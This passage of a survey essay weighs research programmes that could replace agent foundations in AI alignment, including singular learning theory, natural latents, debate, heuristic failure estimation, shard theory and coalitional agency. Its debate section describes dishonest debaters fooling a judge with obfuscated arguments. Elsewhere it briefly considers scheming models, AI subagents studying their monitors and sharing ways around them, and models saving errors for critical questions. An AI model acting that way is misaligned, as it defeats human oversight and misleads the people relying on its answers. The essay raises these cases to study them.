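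A proof that no suitable theory of agency exists would be a much stronger reason to retreat. One LessWrong user has considered what such a proof would require, modeling it on Immanuel Kant's argument that nobody can prove that God exists. Kant listed every kind of definition of God he thought possible and argued that none was strong enough to support a proof. A similar refutation of agent foundations would list every level of abstraction at which someone could define agency and show that no definition at any level is strong enough to yield the theorems that alignment needs.

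The user illustrates these levels with computation, where each lower level adds facts that the one above it leaves out. The most abstract level concerns what is computable at all. The next concerns which computations are efficient, the third concerns which are practical under physical laws like ours, and the last concerns what a particular chip does.

Shah's objection that every behaviour maximises something shows on a small scale how part of such a refutation might work. But his opponents could answer it by adding to the definition the condition that utility depends only on final outcomes. A full refutation would have to deal with every such addition, and it is hard to see how anyone could know they had covered them all. The user admits this difficulty and has marked the post as incoherent pending a major revision. The attempt may still be worthwhile, since a definition that survived it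 might point to a theory nobody has tried.

Researchers will probably have to decide whether to retreat on incomplete evidence, and they need not all leave. When A's chance has fallen to equal B's, Kitcher's formula assigns 20 researchers to each. As A's prospects decline further, more people should move, until only a few are left to keep its methods alive in case the majority is wrong. A field can retreat gradually, but a researcher who moves to B should be willing to drop the plans and arguments that made sense only for A.

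## Alternatives in the theory of learning, concepts and computation

Researchers who moved away from agent foundations could join one of several programmes in the mathematics of learning and computation. These programmes make different assumptions about what future AI will be like, and those assumptions affect whether each would still be useful if the theory of agents failed.

### A science of deep learning

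Anyone who works on aligning superintelligence before it exists has to assume something about it. Strong assumptions make it easier to prove or measure things, but they may be false. Supporters of a science of deep learning think that much practical safety work assumes too much, because it expects future systems to resemble present chatbots, and that agent foundations assumes too little, because it expects only that they will be agents of some kind. These supporters would assume only that future systems will be neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

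They offer this as a more tractable answer to the sharp left turn. Safety methods found by trial and error might stop working after the turn. But the AI would still be a neural network, so a general law about how networks learn should still hold, and researchers can look for such laws in the networks they already have. The approach also suits the problem of a network learning a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, because that problem arises in training.

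Researchers in the physicist Max Tegmark's group have proposed a law that bears directly on the sharp left turn. They found evidence that networks acquire abilities in small separate pieces, which they call quanta, and tend to learn the most useful pieces first. If they are right, a network is unlikely to learn a compact "core of intelligence" late in training, because it would have learned anything so small and useful much earlier. This doesn't necessarily follow, though, because a small, useful piece can depend on other pieces, just as a child can't learn long division, which is a short procedure, until she can subtract.

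The main reply is that later systems may not be neural networks. Even if the first superhuman AI is a neural network, it might write a search program by hand or build a machine that learns by the brain's rules. Human values would have to survive that change too, and laws about gradient descent would not help. Stopping AI development at that point would be about as hard as stopping it now.

This reply works against anyone who expects a science of deep learning to be enough to solve alignment, but it is weaker against someone who wants only to get the first such AI right and then have it help with the next one. That person still needs a reason to trust the AI's judgement about its successor, which is the delegation problem that MIRI began with. A science of deep learning would postpone this problem and perhaps provide better help with it. It also can't determine which goals an AI should have,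 as its supporters accept.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, is one of the more mathematical parts of this science. It describes a trained network by the shape of its loss, meaning its average error as a function of its weights. In most networks, many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, which violates the assumptions of classical statistics.

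The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε<sup>λ</sup>. With two weights u and v and a loss of u² + v², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u − v)², the weights can rise or fall together without changing the loss. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A smaller λ means that the data constrain the weights less, and in this sense the solution is simpler. The local version of λ describes the region around one particular solution in the same way.

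The theory's best-known result concerns a Bayesian reasoner, who spreads probability over every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, most of the probability lies in regions with a low free energy, which is approximately

F<sub>n</sub> = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region. For example, one solution might have a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while a simpler one has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20. After 1,000 examples their free energies are about 445 and 248, so the reasoner favours the simpler one. After 100,000 examples they are about 10,576 and 11,230, and the more accurate one wins. The switch comes at about 31,000 examples.

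If two solutions fit the data equally well, λ determines which one is favoured. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this to influence which of two rules a network learns. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()()). The training data included no strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore score perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets, and most learned to count.

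Wang and Murfet then estimated how each training string affected λ for each rule, and added more strings of the kinds that mattered most. Both rules give the same answer on all of these strings. The original networks got 31% of the left-out strings right on average. With extra strings that raised λ for nesting, all 100 retrained networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. With a different set of extra strings, the average rose to about 50%. This second set was meant to make counting more complex, but it made nesting simpler instead.

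The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian reasoner, but real training follows a single path through the space of weights. Wang and Murfet hypothesize that the two match, and their experiment provides some evidence for this in very small networks.

Language models are a harder test because nobody knows the true value of λ for a large one. Mathematicians are still working on much smaller cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), for example, derives limits on λ at points where an earlier formula does not directly apply. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues therefore looked for an independent check on estimates of λ. They proved that a sender can transmit n pieces of data with a message about λ log n longer than the shortest possible one, so λ should be related to how far a network can be compressed.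 In the Pythia family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, models with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether this geometry reveals what the parts of a model do. They divided a billion-weight Pythia model into 144 parts and used interventions to find the 26 that match brackets. At 154 points in training, they measured how steeply the loss rose when they moved a part's weights, and how much the model's predictions changed when they switched the part off. Changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51.

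Most of that correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each part's steepness with the importance of a typical part, rather than with that part's own importance, the correlation was still 0.50. Steepness is also ordinary curvature, which statisticians could measure without singular learning theory. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, had a correlation of only 0.09 for the 26 bracket-matching parts. The standard way of estimating λ had a more basic fault, because it is supposed to sample networks close to the trained one but moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions.

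Ji and colleagues fixed this by restricting how far the weights could move. At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 parts by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of switching them off. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

The best practical result so far comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They worked with a reward model, a network that scores answers and that developers use to train other models. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. To correct this, the researchers sampled many networks close to the trained one. If the networks that did better on a certain training example also did better at recognising plain correct answers, they gave that example more weight. The rule comes from a formula for how an average loss φ responds to extra weight on one example:

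χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss over all of them.

After retraining on the reweighted examples, the nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer had the fancier style. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right answer had the fancier style, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Retraining also had a serious side effect on harmless requests that a model should answer, where accuracy in the easy cases fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training examples in which a short refusal was the worse answer. Restoring the normal weight of these examples removed about two-thirds of the drop.

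A science of deep learning should make it possible to trace a failure to its cause in the training data. But the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. The method also took about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, while a rival method that needs no retraining had raised scores by 13.2 points on similar questions with a different model.

Singular learning theory would still hold if agent foundations failed, since none of its theorems mentions agents. For the same reason, it does not settle questions about goals. Resolution admits that the theory may provide the "knobs" for influencing a model but not the right settings. If an honest model and a scheming one fit the training data equally well, a Bayesian reasoner would favour the one with the lower λ, but nobody knows which one that is. In the bracket task, most networks learned the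 unwanted rule.

The usual results also assume examples come independently from a fixed source. An AI that chooses its own training data would violate this assumption, and one that rewrites its own code may no longer have the same weights to study. The theory doesn't explain how a system should reason about itself.

### Natural abstractions

Another worry is that an AI might think in concepts that people can't understand. Wentworth, who wants True Names for the central concepts of alignment, hopes this will not happen. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful.

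Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise condition under which one mind's concept is certain to have a translation in another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a concept that summarises what they have in common. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two requirements:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
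- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits.

For example, a coin might come up heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with the two biases equally likely. Alice tosses it several times in the morning and the same number of times in the afternoon. Once she knows the bias, she can't use the morning's results to predict the afternoon's any better, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Whether it satisfies redundancy depends on the number of tosses.

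| Tosses in each half of the day | Uncertainty about the bias after seeing one half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits |

The bias is a poor natural latent when each half has one toss, because a single result leaves a lot of doubt about the bias, but it is a very good one when each half has nine.

Now suppose that Bob makes the same predictions as Alice but has no concept of bias. He remembers the full list of the morning's results and uses it to predict the afternoon's. His list also satisfies mediation, and Alice can work out the bias from it almost perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of any concept that Bob could use to explain the connection between the two parts. They also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. The result also holds approximately. With nine tosses,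 Bob's concept can leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In the article's less tidy example, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch was mostly heads. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias will have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

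Critics of the broader hypothesis point out that nobody in 1600 had a correct concept of temperature, one of the hypothesis's standard examples. This counts against the idea that any intelligent mind will form the natural concepts, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which covers only minds that already make the right predictions and can fully explain how the parts of the world are connected. Nobody in 1600 could do this for the molecules in two jars of gas.

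This work could still be useful if agent foundations failed, depending on why it failed. Wentworth is part of that field in the broad sense, and his theorem is about idealised Bayesian agents, but it uses only their beliefs. The theorem would therefore be as useful as before if researchers gave up on utility functions, but it would face the same problem as the rest of the field if real minds turned out to have nothing much like probabilities.

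The theorem has some bearing on self-modification, because an AI whose goal refers to a natural latent could replace its whole model of the world and still find what it was supposed to care about, as long as the new model explained the same observations. That doesn't mean the AI would go on caring about it, and nobody has shown that what people value is a natural latent. To meet the redundancy condition, it would have to be possible to infer those values separately from different parts of the world, such as the behaviour of two groups of people, and the groups may well disagree.

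### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about the right answer in front of a human judge. Their proposal is one method of scalable oversight, which means extending human supervision to tasks that people can't evaluate directly.

They supported the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only reads a written proof can decide the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

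A board game shows why debate helps a judge so much. A game that lasts 20 moves, with 10 options at each move, can be played in 10²⁰ ways. No judge could check them all to find out whether White can force a win, but the judge can ask one debater to play White and the other Black, and watch a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when she can force a win, so the judge learns the answer from those 20 moves.

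However, the debaters have to play perfectly, which might take an impossible amount of computing. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines this as an argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither could find the flaw in a practical amount of time. For example, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. If the honest debater has to pick one step for the judge to examine and can only guess, she will find the flaw one time in 1,000. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen unintentionally in debate experiments.

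*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

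An argument might have 100 steps that must all be true. If the estimator suspects that one is false but can't tell which, she can give each step a probability of 99%. The prover then has to identify a probability that is clearly wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't do this reliably, and she loses. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

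The new rules make an honest prover's task harder. Even if all 100 steps are true, the estimator can put each at 99%. The prover gains very little by arguing that 99% should be 100%, yet these estimates are compatible with the whole argument being false. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small changes in probability. An argument that needs only 60 of 100 tests to succeed is more stable. With each test at 99%, the expected number of failures is 1, so the chance of 41 or more failures is at most 1 in 41, however the tests are related.

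Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable. So when the protocol fails, it tends to reject a true claim. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake without running any experiments, which is an advantage of formal work, but the mistake also shows the risk of basing a safety decision on a recent proof.

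Debate would remain largely viable if agent foundations failed. It treats the debaters as players trying to win a game, and developers can create that situation through training without a general theory of agents. However, training must find the right strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* notes that training can reach only an approximate equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. Resolution adds that debate would be useless if training could not reach the safe equilibria in practice. The theorems assume that training reaches them, so experiments will have to show whether it does.

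The guarantee also concerns answers rather than goals. It covers getting almost all questions right on average, but a system that is wrong once in 10,000 questions will still make about 100 mistakes in a million. This may be acceptable if the mistakes are scattered at random, but not if the system has aims of its own and can save its mistakes for the questions that matter most.

Debate addresses one part of the problem of trusting a smarter successor, because a weak judge can check a strong debater without predicting everything it will do. But the judge needs a question that people can state clearly, such as "Does this function return the right value?" The question "Will this AI still share our values after it has redesigned itself?" is too vague, at least until someone breaks it down into claims that a person can assess.

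### Heuristic arguments

If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's internal structure instead of by running it.

Its researchers hope to do this with heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof and usually start from the assumption that things are independent unless there is a known reason they are not. For example, a model might fail only when two internal signals are both very strong, and each might be that strong for one input in 30,000. The model will fail about once in 900 million inputs if the signals are independent, but could fail as often as once in 30,000 if the same feature of the input causes both. A good estimator would start from the first figure and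 revise it when it finds the common cause.

An estimate based on the structure of an artificial neuron can be more accurate than one based on sampling. Suppose a neuron receives a number z from a standard normal distribution and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It follows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006, and reducing this error to a tenth would take a million inputs. In 2025 Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured more generally that, for any way of estimating a quantity, some method that works from the structure does at least as well.

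*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports the centre's progress on this conjecture. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer feeds into the next. The paper gives a method for estimating the average loss of wide MLPs without running them on any samples, and shows in theory and in experiments that this is substantially more efficient than sampling.

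These networks were untrained and had random weights, which makes the problem much easier. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small random contributions, so its total is close to a normal distribution and formulas like the one above apply. Training creates connections between neurons that depend on the task, and an estimator would have to discover them. Developers can't yet use a method that works only before training to predict how often a finished model will fail.

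Of all these programmes, heuristic arguments depend least on the theory of agents. An estimator needs a network, a source of inputs and an event whose probability someone wants to know. But the developer has to define the event. This is easy when the event is a program printing a certain word. A developer who wants to know how often a model will betray its users first needs a test that recognises betrayal, which raises again the question of what it means for a system to have a goal.

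An AI that acts in the world also causes trouble for the estimate, because it partly determines its own later inputs, and if it modifies itself, it changes the network that the estimate was about. The programme has more to offer on the problem of reflection, because heuristic estimators may get around the Löbian obstacle, but so far this is only a hope.

### Failing for the same reasons

If agent foundations fails because agency has no clean definition, these programmes would not necessarily fail too. Singular learning theory and heuristic arguments don't use a definition of agency, and debate needs only players who try to win. Natural latents depend on the ideal agent's probabilistic beliefs, which are less disputed than its preferences.

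Agent foundations might also fail by proving theorems about idealised systems that never come close enough to real ones. All four alternatives share this risk. Singular learning theory assumes that training matches Bayesian reasoning, which nobody has proved. Wentworth and Lorell's agents are perfect Bayesians, the debate theorems assume that training finds good strategies, and the newest estimation method works on untrained networks.

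The alternatives do have an advantage here, because researchers can measure how far a theoretical result is from practice, while nobody can yet measure the distance between an ideal agent and a working AI. Ji and colleagues saw how far a result about artificial bracket strings was from ordinary language when the figure fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text. Researchers can repeat that measurement next year to see whether the gap has narrowed.

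The programmes might also fill some of one another's gaps. Resolution hopes that learning theory will show when to intervene in training and that debate will help decide what the intervention should aim at. Even together, the two would be hard to apply to an AI that proposed to replace itself with something other than a neural network. Learning theory would not apply to the replacement. The AI's developers could hold a debate about whether to accept it, but they would first have to state what the new system must share with the old one to be safe, which researchers in agent foundations have been trying to work out since 2014.

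## Alternatives that begin from biology, groups or philosophy

Researchers who doubt the ideal agent can still study agency from a different starting point. In the LessWrong thread on alternatives to agent foundations, users proposed in December 2020 starting with living cells, treating minds as carriers of ideas, reopening the philosophical questions behind the theory, or modelling an agent that can do philosophy. Two later programmes, shard theory and Richard Ngo's coalitional agency, are more developed. Both concern how one agent can form from many smaller parts.

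### Starting from cells

*"Bottom-up" agent foundations*, one of the answers in the thread, proposes that researchers start with viruses, move on to cells and whole bodies, and then extrapolate to very powerful agents. Researchers would have plenty of data. The answer says that much of the theory probably won't apply to AI, but that the part about cancer suppression might, because a body has to solve a version of the problem that Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment.

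Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* describes cancer as cheating. The cells in a body cooperate, and a cell that hogs resources and divides faster than its neighbours will take over unless something stops it. If cheaters start as one cell in a million and multiply 5% faster than other cells in each generation, they will equal the others in number after about 283 generations, because 1.05²⁸³ is roughly a million. If the body kills a fraction d of the cheaters in each generation, their numbers relative to other cells change by a factor of 1.05(1 − d). This factor is below 1 when d is more than about 4.8%, so the body can stop cheaters from taking over without killing all of them.

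Larger bodies need stronger defences against cancer. Elephants get cancer less often than people do, even though they have roughly 70 times as many cells. If a person had a 20% chance of getting cancer and an elephant's cells were equally risky, the elephant's chance would be 1 − 0.8⁷⁰, or almost 100%. One likely reason elephants get less cancer is that they have about 20 copies of TP53, while people have one. This gene makes damaged cells stop dividing or die.

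These defences can also get in the way of useful work. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand and Treat Cancer* explains that cells near a wound have to multiply and move to heal it, so the body temporarily tolerates behaviour it would normally suppress, which gives cancer an opening. A developer running thousands of copies of a model might face the same trade-off between stopping rogue copies and letting the others show initiative.

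The analogy is weakest where intelligence matters. Tumours evolve ways to hide from the immune system, but nearly all have to start again in each new body. An AI subagent could study the system that monitors it and tell other copies of itself what it had learned. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post about how cooperating organisms become a single unit of selection, argues that subagents can never be perfectly aligned, because noise limits how precisely anything can align them. The post describes the remaining misalignment as mostly harmless and even useful, since it provides variation for selection to work on, but this is less reassuring when the subagents can plan.

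The bottom-up approach has so far produced more classifications than laws. *61. Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* (2025) distinguishes tools such as hammers and ribosomes, which have a purpose but no goal, from simple agents, which pursue one fixed goal. Viruses are a marginal case. *A phylogeny of agents* compares the models of agency that different sciences use, and treats calling something an agent as a choice about how to model it. If that is right, a biologist and an economist could correctly describe the same ant colony in different ways, and there might be no single theory of agency for the bottom-up approach to reach.

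Researchers could test the approach by using cell biology to predict how much policing a growing population of AI agents needs. They could then let successful agents copy themselves and watch whether cheats spread. If the prediction failed for reasons the biology could not explain, they would have little reason to extrapolate further.

### Minds as carriers of ideas

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a belief, that people copy from one another. *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) treats memes as a second replicator alongside genes, meaning that they evolve in their own right. A meme can therefore spread without helping its carriers, as a chain letter does.

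The memetic answer in the 2020 thread suggests that agents may be to memes as ships are to seafarers. Kokotajlo makes nearly the same comparison in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds*, so the answer is probably his. A ship's course depends on its crew as well as its hull, and an AI's behaviour might similarly depend heavily on ideas it has picked up. Donald Hobson objected that AI systems need not be like this just because people are. Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility. Hobson's objection is weaker for language models, because they learn from human culture, but a model that can repeat an idea will not necessarily act on it.

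The answer in the thread also argued that progress might be quick because hardly anyone had studied memetics, and mentioned only one academic work, Susan Blackmore's book *The Meme Machine*. But the field had its own journal from 1997 to 2005, and in the last issue the researcher Bruce Edmonds argued that memetics had failed to produce substantive results. Some people had tried the subject and given up, so its neglect is not a good reason for optimism. One persistent difficulty is telling where one idea ends and the next begins.

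*Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (2021) describes an experiment with neural-network agents that chose which messages to exchange. Messages became faithful copies of one another, while new ones still appeared, only when the agents could exert selection pressure on each other. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti wrote three posts on memetics and alignment at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, where Kokotajlo coached them. They asked whether advanced AI could develop its own culture, and cautioned that they were not experts in AI safety.

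Researchers could test the comparison with ships directly by checking whether the messages an agent has received help predict its next action, beyond what its training and instructions already predict. The test would need a record like the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026. If the messages didn't improve the predictions, the comparison would be misleading for those agents.

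### Reopening the philosophical questions

Another contributor to the thread argued that agent foundations is very hard to do correctly, and that its difficulties are a reason to recheck the philosophical foundations. Difficulty alone is weak evidence of a problem with the foundations. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, without needing a new idea of what a whole number is. Conflicting answers from reasonable definitions, such as those the rival decision theories give, are more worrying.

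*Ground of Agency/Mindness* lists other intuitions about what an agent is. The standard model starts with something that robustly wants an outcome. A theorist could instead start with something that acts for reasons, something that maintains itself while adapting to change, or a mind, which thinks and learns but might not act at all. These starting points would lead to different theories, since a bacterium maintains itself but doesn't obviously have reasons. The essay also raises the question of whether agents are just one type of adaptive system, but it does not develop any of these ideas into a theory.

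Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, uses philosophical doubt to choose between research programmes. Worley expects alignment to end in either near-total success or catastrophe, and so argues that, other things being equal, ignoring a programme that would have worked is better than pursuing one that will fail unexpectedly. Worley concludes that researchers should be careful about which assumptions they make. This is good advice for deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI, but it is less convincing for deciding what to study, because a theory that fails on paper hurts nobody, and a field that ignored every doubtful programme might have no theory to use when it needed one.

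Formal work can sometimes settle whether a philosophical complaint is justified. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove the common claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. They focused on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Their work gives critics and defenders precise claims to argue about.

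A return to philosophy would succeed if it led mathematicians to abandon a definition or try to prove a different theorem. If they were still using the same definitions several years later, it would be hard to say what the philosophy had achieved.

### An agent that can do philosophy

AIXI can plan and learn, but nothing in it leads it to ask what reasoning is. Existing models also cannot account for people's desire to come up with good models. *Try to solve metaphilosophy* argues that researchers should look for a model of an agent that does ask questions like what reasoning is, and credits the idea largely to Wei Dai, the computer scientist who proposed updateless decision theory.

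In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says AIs could use this ability to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is justified and true, but most people would say she doesn't know the time, so the definition needs repair. An AI instructed never to deceive anyone might similarly have to decide whether letting a modified copy answer in its name counts as deception. If it extended the concept in a way that people would reject, it could cause harm while trying to follow its instructions.

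No one has produced a formal model of this process. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* offers definitions that could go into one. It defines philosophy as research that breaks reality as a whole into useful domains, as a science does with its own subject. It defines wisdom as rules of thumb for predicting what will happen if an agent uses other rules of thumb. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* complains that people have no good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be. The commenter also worries that AI might overtake people in most fields but lag behind in philosophy, by which point it could be too late to stop.

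Language models can now discuss the nature of reasoning, although nobody has a formal theory of how to do this well. Researchers could test their ability by training a model only on text from before 1963, when Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and asking it to find a counterexample. They would also have to remove Bertrand Russell's 1948 example of a stopped clock, which can serve as a similar counterexample. Testing whether the model could then improve the definition would be harder, because philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is.

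### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner introduced shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people acquire values. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Their main example is a baby who learns to grab juice that she can see. Once she has a rough model of the room, she may turn around, notice juice behind her and grab it. The reward strengthens both the turning and the grabbing. As she learns to plan, her juice shard "bids" for plans that lead to juice, while other shards bid for plans that lead to other things. If she keeps turning between the juice and a friendly adult, she gets neither, so she learns to follow plans that several shards bid for.

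If AI systems learn in this way, rewards might give them many values that depend on the situation, rather than one goal. The name "shard theory" frustrates Ngo, who thinks it is neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He agrees that agents are built from smaller parts, but wants to know how simple heuristics combine into increasingly goal-directed subagents. Pope and Turner said that shards are not full subagents, and that most optimise only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thinks this avoids the most interesting question of how rational agents emerge from shards.

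A more sympathetic critic similarly complained that shard theory begins with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but does little to explain how the first turn into the second. Turner admitted the gap was substantial. He also replied that shard theory differs from the usual view of heuristics because it is about how heuristics interlock and build up intelligence. He had stopped writing about the theory partly because he was burned out and partly because he wanted to test its basic assumptions by experiment.

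In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner and colleagues could make the network ignore the cheese, or head for a spot with no cheese, by changing a few of its internal signals. This fits the idea that separate influences compete for control. But the network was small, and the experiment did not show a shard developing into an agent. To settle the dispute with Ngo, researchers would need to follow a network through training and see whether its separate influences begin to plan and bargain.

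### Coalitional agency

In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Ngo sketches his own account of how parts become a whole. He calls it coalitional agency and describes his ideas as half-formed. "Scale-free" means that the same principles would apply to part of a mind, a whole person and a country.

Ngo objects to expected utility theory partly because it separates goals from beliefs, although people build both out of the same concepts. Suppose a girl wants to protect every fish in the sea, and thinks whales are fish. When she learns that whales are mammals, she has to reconsider her goal as well as her beliefs, but the theory has no rule for reconsidering goals.

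He also thinks the theory is too rigid about how agents combine. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. For example, two parents have one toy to give to Anna or Ben, and it is worth 1 to whichever child gets it. If the children's weights are a and b, giving it to Anna scores a, giving it to Ben scores b, and tossing a coin scores (a + b)/2. The toss never scores higher than both alternatives, so the parents can't strictly prefer it for its fairness. If the parents rely on what the children say, Ben also has a reason to claim the toy is worth 2 to him.

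Active inference avoids separating goals from beliefs by treating goals as a type of prediction. On this view, a body that predicts a temperature of 37°C will shiver to make the prediction come true. Filan (2024), in *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, discussed active inference and "hierarchical agency" with Kulveit, whose Alignment of Complex Systems group studies systems made up of people and AIs. Ngo has donated to the group, but he thinks active inference lacks a good account of how parts with conflicting goals deal with one another. Averaging is a sensible way to combine conflicting estimates, such as when two equally reliable maps put a shop 400 and 600 metres away. It can fail for conflicting goals, because a man who half wants to go to a party and half wants to stay at home would satisfy neither wish by going halfway.

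Ngo would replace both theories with one in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents whose decision rules give each member a reason to be honest. His sketch uses prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to combine values. A simple auction can reward honest bidding. Suppose hunger and tiredness have 10 credits each, and the highest bidder controls the next hour but pays only the amount the other bid. Hunger values the hour at 6 and tiredness values it at 4. If both bid honestly, hunger wins and pays 4. Hunger would gain nothing by bidding 9 instead, and by bidding 3 it would lose an hour worth 2 credits more to it than the price. After the honest bids, hunger has 6 credits left, so tiredness has a better chance of winning later.

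Ngo also thinks new values can grow out of old ones. A person starts with a few wants and adopts strategies for satisfying them, and some of these strategies become values. He therefore wants a system that helps reach compromises between a person's goals, rather than one that classifies every goal as either an end or a means.

Voting is a weak point in the sketch. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that uses only rankings, involves no chance and lets any of three or more options win must either make one voter a dictator or sometimes reward a voter for lying. Ngo would have to use chance, restrict what the members can want, or accept some dishonesty. A powerful faction might also change the rules, so the coalition would need an equivalent of the body's defences against cancer.

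*Why Not Subagents?* argues that parts with conflicting preferences have an incentive to merge into one utility maximiser. If so, coalitions may be only a stage on the way to the ideal agent. Ngo reasonably replies that the members would first have to agree on how to weight their preferences, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

Ngo has offered a research direction rather than a finished theory. He has since decided to hire research assistants, and expects to spend most of a year's donation budget on them if this goes well. Researchers could test the idea by training AI systems on several conflicting rewards and offering them a coin toss between the outcomes. If the systems strictly preferred the toss to any single outcome, no weighted sum of utilities over those outcomes could explain that preference. If more capable systems came closer to following a fixed weighted sum,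 the older theory would describe them better. Taking turns between goals would be weaker evidence for Ngo's idea, because satisfying a goal can make it less pressing anyway, as eating reduces hunger.

### Which programmes would fail together

The table compares these approaches with the programmes in learning, concepts and computation. Altair thinks that what an agent is made of doesn't matter to a theory of agency, and most of the newer approaches are based on the same view. Singular learning theory also applies beyond neural networks. In *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet explains that "singular" refers to a property of a class of statistical models. But AI safety researchers are interested in the theory mainly because neural networks have this property.

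| Programme | Needs a formal theory of agency? | Assumes neural networks? | Can people test it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of cells and other simple systems | Only to extrapolate to AI | No | Yes |
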